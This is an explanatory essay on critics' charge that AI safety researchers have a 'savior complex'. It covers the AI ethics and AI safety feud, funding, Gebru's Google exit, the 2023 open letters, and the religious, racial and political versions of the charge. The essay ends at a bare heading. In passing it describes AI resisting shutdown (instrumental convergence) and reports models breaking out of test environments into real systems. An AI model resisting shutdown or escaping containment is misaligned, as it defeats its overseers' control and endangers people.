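# The "savior complex" critique of AI safety researchers: race, gender and the evidence

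## What are AI safety and AI ethics, and how did they come to quarrel?

Critics who accuse artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers of a "savior complex" say that these researchers are mostly white, well-off men who see themselves as humanity's rescuers, and that this distorts which dangers of AI get attention. The critique is part of a longer quarrel between the fields of AI safety and AI ethics, which share a subject and, nominally, a goal.

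AI safety is research and advocacy to keep very capable AI systems from causing catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labor. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. He counts deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use among the usual concerns of AI ethics. Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side.

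### The ideas behind AI safety

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes in its glossary that AI ethics researchers often use "existential" more widely, for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Two people can therefore argue about whether AI poses an "existential" risk and mean different things by the word.

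Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good. It gave AI safety much of its early money and staff. Many effective altruists hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its starting premise, which Bristow and colleagues use to define it loosely, is that a person alive in the far future should count for as much as a person alive today. If the future could also hold vastly more people than the present, and people now can affect how it goes, then preventing extinction begins to outrank almost everything else. Someone who rejects all of this can still worry about extinction, because a danger only years away would threaten people who are already alive.

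Häggström argues for fearing AI in particular in steps. First, engineers can in principle build a machine far better than any human at the skills that matter for taking over the world, and they may do so fairly soon. Second, unless they take great care, the machine's goals may differ badly from ours. He bases this second step on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent system will pursue certain things, including resources and its own survival, whatever its final goal, and so will resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Safety researchers call the task of giving AI systems the right goals "alignment." Häggström concedes that nobody has strictly proved the second step, but he thinks the literature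 supports it well enough that ignoring it would be foolish. According to Bristow and colleagues' summary, critics in AI ethics reply that safety researchers do not describe how an AI would cause the catastrophe, and that they assign probabilities to it without evidence.

### Who pays and who employs

Rich donors from the technology industry paid for much of early AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported several of its institutes. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the field's largest charitable funder. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Safety researchers now work inside AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, at nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, in universities, and in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

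AI ethics researchers work largely in universities and civil-society groups, often with grants from older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. Some technology companies have also employed them. Reliable counts are scarce. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and found that 70.9 percent worked in academia, but the sample came mainly from attendees of one research conference, so it probably underrepresents researchers in company laboratories.

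### Two beginnings

The modern literature on AI as an existential risk began with a few writers outside the AI industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on existential risks in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Bo and colleagues trace AI safety's intellectual roots to these two men. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership, including Elon Musk, who within months gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks.

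AI ethics has more academic roots, in research on algorithmic bias, in critical theory, and in the study of how science and technology interact with society. According to Bo and colleagues, it gained momentum once AI systems in everyday use began to do visible, documented harm. The best-known demonstration is "Gender Shades" (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, which tested products already on sale and did not depend on any theory of future AI. They ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament, from three African and three European countries, through three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from the face. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

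Buolamwini and Gebru presented that study in February 2018 at the first meeting of the conference now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Another annual conference, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), first met the same month. The two conferences gave AI ethics researchers places to publish that were independent of effective altruism. Within a year, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, were writing about how to bridge "near-term" and "long-term" concerns about AI.

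### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru went on to lead Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. "Stochastic Parrots," as the paper is commonly known, warned about the models' expense, environmental harm and tendency to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). Google demanded that Gebru take her name off the paper. She refused, and in early December 2020 she lost her job.

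Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned, as Time records. They disagree about how to read an email in which Gebru set conditions for staying and offered to work out a leaving date if Google would not meet them. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's bar for publication. He also said that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone managers had consulted in reviewing it, and that Google accepted her decision to resign. Gebru answered that she had made no such decision and that the company cut her off at once, while she was on vacation. Less than two weeks later she gave a long account to MIT Technology Review (2020), on which Google declined to comment. Neither side denies that she set conditions or that Google ended her employment before she had named a date.

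No AI safety organization had a part in this, but it matters to the quarrel because Gebru and her co-authors later became some of the most prominent critics of AI safety. In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with foundation money, outside any technology company.

### The open letters of 2023

In November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a talk about the AI safety work he had recently begun at OpenAI. He said that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other," and he compared them to the feuding liberation fronts in a Monty Python film.

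The general public learned of the feud the following March, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", and Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major responded within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, but said that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these. They wrote that the people and companies deploying AI systems were already causing harm, and they called for regulation to enforce transparency and accountability.

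A second letter came from the Center for AI Safety in May 2023. It was one sentence long and called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In response, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a longtime critic of the industry, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story."

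Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but after reading the literature he concluded that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The closest he found on the safety side were occasional snide remarks and statements that ranked one risk above another. Hinton, for example, said that machines displacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he insisted that those needed urgent attention too. This is one person's reading, and he takes a side in the dispute. Bristow and colleagues report that some safety advocates were harsher, dismissing the concerns of AI ethics as "pet issues" or as a fight over status, and gloating over their own press coverage. Some of this is hard to check because Bristow and colleagues withheld several references to protect individuals.

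### Coxon's resignation

The argument flared up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic (accounts of the date range from September 7 to 9). The companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it and raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two people still at Anthropic publicly backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science and who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than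 10 percent.

Others had said much the same before, to far smaller audiences. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had already turned against data centers and their effect on electricity bills. If he is right, a grievance of the kind AI ethics researchers had long raised made the public more receptive to a warning from AI safety. He does not test this explanation, and he offers an alternative, that beliefs can spread through repetition whether or not they are true.

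Within the week, Lennard (2026) revived the old objection in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complaining that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published the same day in another left-wing American magazine, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The science writer Philip Ball sided with Lennard in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself had imposed.

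Gebru joined in on October 1, two days after President Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that claims of existential risk were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture," meaning that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. She accused three chief executives, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing law. She and Coxon hold similar views on whether those companies can safely police themselves.

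### Two stereotypes

Bristow and colleagues set out the caricature of each camp in order to take it apart.

| | The stereotype of AI ethics | The stereotype of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Bias, inequality, mistreated workers, environmental damage | Human extinction, brought about by an AI with the wrong goals |
| Root of the problem | Social: technology reflects and amplifies prejudice | Technical: nobody can fully specify human goals in code |
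| Recent AI progress | Hype | Every bit as important as its makers claim |
| Developers' control over the outcome | Large, so they should answer for what they build | Limited by geopolitics and competition |
| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects both | Takes its motivation from both |

Each stereotype comes with grievances. AI ethics researchers see an insular, well-funded group that diverts money and regulators' attention from people whom AI is already hurting. AI safety researchers see critics who dismiss the risk of catastrophe with insults instead of sound arguments and refuse to consider how fast the technology is improving. To them, working only on today's algorithmic harms can seem futile if a catastrophe is coming.

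Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the camps differ. They write that the root disagreement is arguably about how likely an AI is to escape human control, because views on urgency, money and the other side's good faith all follow from it. They also find a difference in values. Safety research leans toward the utilitarian goal of protecting the greatest number of people, including future people, while ethics research gives priority to those who bear the worst burdens now.

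They object to sorting everyone into two groups on that basis. The labels are misleading, because longtermism is itself an ethical position and a biased policing algorithm is a safety problem for the person it flags. "Long-term" was already a poor name for a danger that many expected within a decade. It fits even less well since the summer of 2026, when, according to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. People also disagree about many separate questions, including whether open release of powerful models is dangerous and whether AI companies hold too much power, and their view on one doesn't determine their view on another. Nor do opinions divide neatly by party. After Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell," and Bernie Sanders, on the left, promised a bill to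 pause AI development.

The two camps have much in common. Bristow and colleagues write that both think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and that both support many of the same policy proposals. They also believe that most people in the field would welcome a truce, but they offer no survey evidence, and they acknowledge that some people reject the idea that both sides have value.

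### People in both camps

Some people fit neither camp. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has spent years challenging exaggerated claims about AI, signed the 2023 pause letter. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he rejected the idea of extinction by 2030 and said that such talk had made AI's present harms worse, but he also defended Coxon against false stories about his career. Bengio, who signed both 2023 letters, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence for governments and calls for better data on both deepfakes and manipulation by AI.

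Institutions have also started to bring the two fields together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds an annual conference for both, and Bo and colleagues recruited there because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it draws a substantial number of technical safety researchers. The two fields' work has not yet merged, however. In Bo and colleagues' survey and interviews, technical researchers tended to value studies of people less than other participants did, and they collaborated across disciplines less often.

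## What do critics mean by a savior complex?

The idea of a savior complex is far more common in this debate than the phrase. No prominent critic, Gebru included, appears to have used the words "savior complex" about AI safety researchers. The closest wording is "superhero complex," from *Why are men so scared of robots?* (Rudra, 2023), a New Statesman essay mainly about Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, neither of whom does safety research. Shamira Ahmed's *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance* describes a "white saviour complex" in AI, but the term refers to Western governments, experts and donors who export their own AI rules to the rest of the world. Emil Michael, the US undersecretary of defense, wrote in 2026 that Dario Amodei "has a God-complex," according to *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026).

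"Savior complex" is therefore a label for several accusations that critics often make together:

- **Psychological:** safety researchers need to be heroes.
- **Religious:** their story has a coming god, a doomsday and a chosen few.
- **Racial:** they are white saviors who decide for everyone else.
- **Political:** they claim that only they can be trusted to build or govern AI.

Someone could be guilty of any one of these and innocent of the rest.

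### The need to be a hero

Rudra published her essay the day after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. She argued that the men she discussed were fixated on AI because they had "a desire to play superhero." Many geeky men, she wrote, thirst for a recognition they cannot get in real life. Her examples included Sunak, who had talked more about the dangers of AI as his poll ratings fell, and Musk, who has encouraged comparisons with Iron Man and said he had bought Twitter to defeat a "zombie apocalypse." The only researcher among them is Nick Bostrom, whose website carried a poem about life at his Oxford institute: "daytime a tweedy don/at dark a superhero."

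This is weak evidence about AI safety researchers. Sunak's ratings fell in the same months that GPT-4 came out and hundreds of scientists signed a statement about extinction, so he had reasons besides his ratings to take up the subject. Bostrom's poem reads as a self-deprecating joke.

Other writers have made the charge about related groups. *Defective Altruism* (2022), in the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, complained that anyone who takes the name "effective altruist" adopts "being better than other people" as an identity. Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) analyzed Amodei's call to slow AI development as a case of self-deception. Goertzel has himself spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

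The charge is more plausible as a claim about incentives than about vanity. If a field's founding idea is that a few people may decide whether humanity survives, its members get status and purpose from that idea, which gives them a reason to keep believing it when the evidence weakens. Some insiders recognize this temptation. *Heroism in AI Safety* (Africa, 2026) describes the "intoxication" of belonging to a small group that alone is preventing catastrophe.

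People's conduct alone is rarely enough to establish their motives. For example, Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to d'Ancona, which admirers can see as generosity and critics as what a would-be savior would do.

### A god, a doomsday and a chosen few

Gebru made an early version of the religious charge in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published in Wired on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She wrote that effective altruists think AGI is probably inevitable and so try to make it good for humanity, which is "akin to creating a benevolent god rather than a devil."

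Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later developed the comparison together. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) summarizes their argument that the movements around AGI, like Christianity, pair a paradise with an apocalypse, because a technology strong enough to remake human existence could also end it. In their account, the threat makes believers want to build the technology first rather than stop. Gebru and Torres call these movements TESCREAL, an acronym for seven schools of thought, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they say share a lineage.

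Nathalie Maréchal took up that work in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Tech Policy Press, September 2026) and called the result "the cult of AI." She says believers expect all-knowing, all-powerful artificial beings to solve every human problem, and so consider it a moral duty to build them as fast as possible. By her account, they also hope to upload their minds and merge with the machines, as successors to *Homo sapiens*. Maréchal used to think such ideas were too strange to be worth debating, but she changed her mind in 2025 because, she writes, "the kooks are now in power."

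Several other writers use religious terms. *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (Bucar, 2026), published in Time, calls tech leaders' beliefs about the future an "eschatology," the theological term for doctrine about the end of the world. The computer scientist Cal Newport accuses AI laboratories of "summoning an AI messiah" when they could be making useful products. An essay from the Social Science Research Council argues that optimists and "doomers" tell the same story about a "quasi-magical entity" and disagree only about how it ends.

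The resemblance to religion is real, but it proves little on its own. Warnings about nuclear war also involved a doomsday and a small group of experts who said they knew how to prevent it. The belief would be religious in a damaging sense if people held it in a way that no event could refute, which would make it a bad guide to policy. If disaster did not come, for example, they could say that it was merely late or that the warnings had worked.

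By that standard the record is mixed, because some safety advocates do put dates on their forecasts. In April 2025 a group that included the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published "AI 2027," a scenario with one ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) noted in late November that 2027, the year the scenario's authors had thought most likely, was about six weeks away, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If the forecast fails, people will be able to see that it failed and how its authors respond.

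Maréchal's description also fits some people much better than others. The believers she describes want superintelligence as soon as possible, whereas people who signed the 2023 pause letter wanted laboratories to slow down.

### White saviors

The Nigerian-American novelist Teju Cole coined the phrase "White Savior Industrial Complex" on Twitter in March 2012. An American charity called Invisible Children had just released "Kony 2012," a hugely popular video that asked Americans to help capture the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony. In tweets quoted by Guernica, Cole wrote that the complex "is not about justice" but about "having a big emotional experience that validates privilege." Two weeks later he expanded them into an essay for The Atlantic.

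Cole's essay was partly about ignorance. He wrote that the kind-hearted American sees hungry people and feeds them but does not "see the patterns of power behind the isolated 'disasters'" (quoted in UUCSJ's *The White-Savior Industrial Complex*). He asked for "a little due diligence" before anyone interferes in other people's lives (quoted in Global Health Justice's *The White-Savior Industrial Complex*, 2023). Nieman Reports' *Teju Cole on What Needs to Change to Better Cover Stories* summarizes his point that aid organizations often do harm because they arrive with an agenda and do not ask local people what they want.

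Cole's essay immediately divided readers. The law blog Opinio Juris, in *Should We Resist the "White Savior Industrial Complex"?* (2012), agreed that campaigns like Kony 2012 often serve the saviors' emotional needs more than the needs of Africans, but found as much to dislike in the essay as to like. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *The White Savior Industrial Complex* (2012) sarcastically imagined villagers who had received HIV drugs and malaria nets from rich Americans reading Cole and rising up in protest. The serious objection behind the comment is that a malaria net works whatever the donor's motives were.

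Cole's phrase only partly fits AI safety. His saviors rescue distant strangers from a danger the saviors do not face, while AI safety researchers say they are trying to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them too. The complaint that the people supposedly being rescued have no say does carry over.

Gebru's Wired essay is the best-known version of that complaint about AI, although she does not cite Cole or use the word "savior." She begins by describing effective altruism as an "overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. Her argument then runs through money:

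1. Effective altruists decide that an AI apocalypse is the world's most pressing problem, and billionaires who share or sympathize with that view pay for work on it.
2. The money goes to companies as well as researchers. OpenAI began with $1 billion in pledges from a group that included Musk and Peter Thiel. Anthropic raised $704 million in 2021, most of it from donors tied to effective altruism.
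3. OpenAI's GPT-3 set off a race to build ever larger models, which produce hateful text, stereotypes and disinformation.
4. People in marginalized groups bear those harms, while the funders say they are saving humanity.

"Research priorities follow the funding," she writes. She ends by rejecting both the techno-utopia Silicon Valley promises and rescue from "a hypothetical AGI apocalypse imagined by the privileged few." As an alternative, she points to Te Hiku Media, which built language technology for te reo Māori under a license meant to ensure that Māori people benefit first from their own data.

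Some links in this chain are stronger than others. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz did fund both safety research and Anthropic. Gebru connects Musk and Thiel to effective altruism mainly through talks they gave at its conferences and a friendly remark by Musk, which is much weaker. She also does not show that a more diverse group with the same donors would have chosen differently, so her essay makes a better case about money than about race. (Effective altruists dispute other parts of it.)

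Silva and Oduro add to the racial argument by building on the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West mistakes one kind of person, the white, bourgeois man, for human beings in general. In their view, the definition of AI safety repeats that mistake because it determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias." They cite a 2023 interview in which Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter."

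Silva and Oduro also examine the frameworks in which AI companies state which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release or develop without further safeguards. The frameworks cover mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Most have no trigger for racial discrimination, even on a large scale, though Silva and Oduro name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. The companies wrote the frameworks themselves, without consulting the communities their products affect.

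Two further arguments support the racial charge. Bristow and colleagues report the view that elites worry about extinction because no lesser AI disaster is likely to reach them. This is a standpoint argument, a claim that people's social position affects which harms they notice. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) warns of an "illusion of neutrality": everybody wants humanity to survive, so putting survival first can seem uncontroversial even though it draws attention away from more immediate harms.

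The racial charge is most persuasive when it concerns consent. A small, unrepresentative group is choosing which risks to study and which to leave for later, on behalf of billions of people it has not asked. That would be a fair complaint even if everyone in the group were kind and the danger were real. One reply is that preventing human extinction would save Black people too, but that does not settle how much attention should go to the harms short of extinction, which Silva and Oduro write about.

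### The claim that only they can be trusted

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, is the fullest version of the political charge. James O'Sullivan, who teaches English and digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that the heads of AI companies have used talk of catastrophe to present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians, burdened with terrible knowledge and awesome responsibility." In his account, this role conveniently requires enormous capital, little regulation and decisions made by very few people. He also argues that abstract puzzles about controlling a machine that does not exist displace questions about surveillance of warehouse workers or automated weapons.

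As evidence, he cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labor but reserved its strongest requirements for the largest models. The order supports his claim about attention but fits poorly with his claim about regulation, since those requirements applied to the companies that he says want to avoid regulation.

Others have directed the charge at Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* says that he acts as if he has "special knowledge about how best to regulate his company," but that, like any chief executive, he wants "to write his own rules."

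Faine Greenwood (2026) made the charge through satire that September, in a blog post titled *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the United States had ignored its aviation experts and handed drone safety to a clique of "Drone Safety Researchers." These researchers fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and use drones to exterminate humanity, and they consider a drone hitting a passenger jet a minor concern. They go to the same parties as the drone companies' employees. When the companies propose a cartel that the clique would oversee, everyone involved assures the public that nothing else can save humanity.

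The joke relies on a conventional principle of regulation, that inspectors should be independent of the industry and know how its products fail in ordinary use. The part about the dogs is weaker, because that summer's break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic gave some support to the fear of losing control of AI.

Alexander (2026), one of the people accused, published the main reply in October, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He adds that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

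This is good evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell products or capture regulators. It doesn't count against the more serious version of the charge, in which the executives are sincere. A person can honestly fear AI and also believe that he is the right person to build it. Coxon described that attitude among Anthropic's staff when he resigned.

### Do critics keep builders and warners apart?

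Critics mostly do not separate AI safety researchers from the people building AI. O'Sullivan is relatively clear that he means the builders, and names Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Maréchal's main targets are billionaires, but she traces their beliefs to movements that also produced many of the people trying to slow AI down. Greenwood describes researchers and company employees as part of one social circle. DAME's *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI*, which appeared soon after the 2023 pause letter, says that men terrified of AI and men thrilled by it adopt "the same posture," because both think people must either conquer AI or surrender to it.

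There is a reasoned case for grouping them. Salon (2024) argued that rationalists (a community devoted to improving human reasoning, closely tied to early AI safety) and effective altruists popularized the idea of AGI and then went to work for the companies racing to build it. The article said that in practice they were "more effective at accelerating AGI than the accelerationists themselves." Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) makes a similar complaint without mentioning race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that two of the safety movement's most influential donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

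People who share this history now hold different positions, however. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) accuses utilitarians inside AI companies of dreaming about a cosmos full of blissful AIs and being willing to risk human extinction to get it. Hendrycks is a safety researcher who runs the Center for AI Safety, which organized the one-sentence statement of 2023, yet he makes much the same accusation against builders that Maréchal does. The political charge loses the most force when critics treat the two groups as one. An executive who says "trust us to build this" is claiming a special role, which is different from wanting a government to stop every company, including the careful ones, even if the person who wants this hopes the government will take his advice.

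The press has meanwhile applied the religious language to AI executives. In October 2026 the news site Axios published *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a guide to the leading chief executives' motives, illustrated with the Ten Commandments in binary code.

### The charge without race

Conservatives and centrists make several of the same accusations but leave out the racial one. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, responded to Coxon's resignation with an article against "AI hysteria." In Quillette, Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and objects only to doom.

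The harshest words came from the Trump administration. Michael's "God-complex" remark came in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, later told a Senate committee that Amodei was "an ideological lunatic." Although d'Ancona, who quotes both men, is not their ally, he also accuses Anthropic of "hubris presenting itself as morality." Hegseth and Michael wanted fewer limits on AI and d'Ancona wants more, so their agreement that Amodei thinks too highly of himself is little help in deciding what should be done. But it does show that most of the critique could still hold even if AI safety were found to be perfectly diverse.

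### What would test each charge

Critics seldom say what would change their minds. The observations below would bear on each charge if researchers collected them.

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They need to be heroes | In anonymous surveys, researchers say they are specially called or irreplaceable, and they resist handing the work to others | They describe an ordinary job and would gladly see governments or strangers take it over |
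| They follow a religion | They stay equally confident when dated forecasts fail, and drive out members who doubt | They say in advance what would change their minds, and lower their estimates when it happens |
| They are white saviors | They set priorities without consulting the people affected, who want something different when pollsters ask | People of other races, sexes and countries report similar fears and hold real power in the field's institutions |
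| They trust only themselves | They oppose outside rules, or support only rules that they would write or enforce | They back inspections, binding limits or a halt that would cost them money and influence |

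## Do AI safety researchers see themselves as saviors?

The most direct test of the charge would be an anonymous survey asking AI safety researchers whether they feel specially called to rescue humanity, but nobody appears to have published one. The existing evidence is indirect. Journalists and scholars have described the community from outside, its members have written about themselves, and one group gave about 125 of them a personality test. The members' own writing is the most plentiful evidence and needs the most caution, because people who write about their motives usually know who will read it.

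### The language of rescue

AI safety recruiters tell young people that they matter enormously. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a student feature from April 2026, describes an attempt to revive the effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania. The previous organizers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety." The new president, Hazem Hassan, explained that he could multiply his effect by running a club and persuading others to go into AI safety, rather than only going into it himself. When he asked for help on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, someone replied that a student group would be a "force multiplier" for producing "value-aligned, high-agency kids."

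Some of the recruiting starts before college. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship picked 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants, offered them scholarships of up to $50,000 and brought them to Berkeley, where alignment researchers spoke about their work. Samuel Ratnam, who attended Atlas and a similar program called Non-Trivial, said Non-Trivial's worksheets feel as though they "indoctrinate you into an ideology." He went back as a facilitator, tried to win over other students, and now does alignment research. Crystal Lin, by contrast, quit as co-president of the University of Toronto's club, saying "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt."

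All this is good evidence of intense recruiting, but weaker evidence of how researchers see themselves. The magazine itself wrote the feature's most messianic phrases, including its title and the line that these students think "they are among the only ones trying to save the world." The feature also covers a handful of students, most of whom have not yet begun a career in the field.

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues studied the community more systematically in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined four ways the community forms and spreads its beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community," whose members share values and methods of deciding what is true. In their account, recruitment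 and research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence*, and chooses a career based on what the club and its forums discuss. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading the community's safety papers in the evenings.

A person in that position gets reading, friends and career advice from one network, so few people nearby have much reason to say that the whole project is mistaken. Safety researchers have noticed this too. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 expert interviews from 2023 and early 2024, lists insularity and too little independent thought among the mistakes participants mentioned most often. The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinion, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute took part, so the sample may not be typical. *Epistemic Norms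 for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their own limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is very small, and only one person coded it. If the pattern holds, these researchers readily admit uncertainty but seldom have anyone else check their work.

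Wanting to belong could explain much of the conformity that critics attribute to a savior complex, and it is a far more common motive. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes about the scene in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes a man called Adrian who liked to talk about moral realism and consciousness, got odd looks at parties, and learned to keep quiet. He now fits in better.

### "The AI Messiah"

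Effective altruists were arguing about the religious comparison six months before Gebru published her Wired essay. In May 2022, Ryan Briggs posted *The AI messiah* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked readers to imagine a stranger who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 100 years but perhaps in 20. If people have prepared, there will be heaven on earth, and if they have not, everyone will die or worse. Briggs wrote that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment have the same form. He gave such arguments almost no weight because people have made many similar claims and so far every one has been wrong. He also listed habits that effective altruists share with churches: they pledge and tithe, many keep special diets, and they meet in small groups to discuss texts by the movement's leading figures.

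The replies were mostly friendly, and the best were about which past claims to count. One commenter offered three warnings that would have sounded just as wild: a physicist in 1942 describing atomic weapons, a doctor in January 2020 describing a new virus, and an Aztec scout in 1519 reporting strangers in giant boats. In each case, the people who prepared would have been right. The same commenter pointed out that believers in a messiah know what he wants, whereas people who fear AI worry about creating something whose goals nobody knows, which is closer to a story about a sorcerer who summons a demon.

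Another commenter, who meant to spend his career on AI safety, conceded that effective altruists, like religious fundamentalists, are unusually willing to act on strange ideas. He thought he was justified in doing so only because his community reasoned more carefully than most, and he saw probably more than a 10 percent chance that its reasoning would get much worse within about five years. A third commenter thought the early converts had weighed the evidence, but expected later ones to join for the reasons people usually join religions, such as conformity, money and respect for leaders.

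Briggs's essay is good evidence that the resemblance is visible from inside, and that in 2022 members could raise it without being shouted down. It is poor evidence of a savior complex, because the messiah in his comparison is the AI. Safety researchers appear in it as the people who tell everyone else to get ready. (Whether such a resemblance should make anyone doubt the warning is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

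### The careful company

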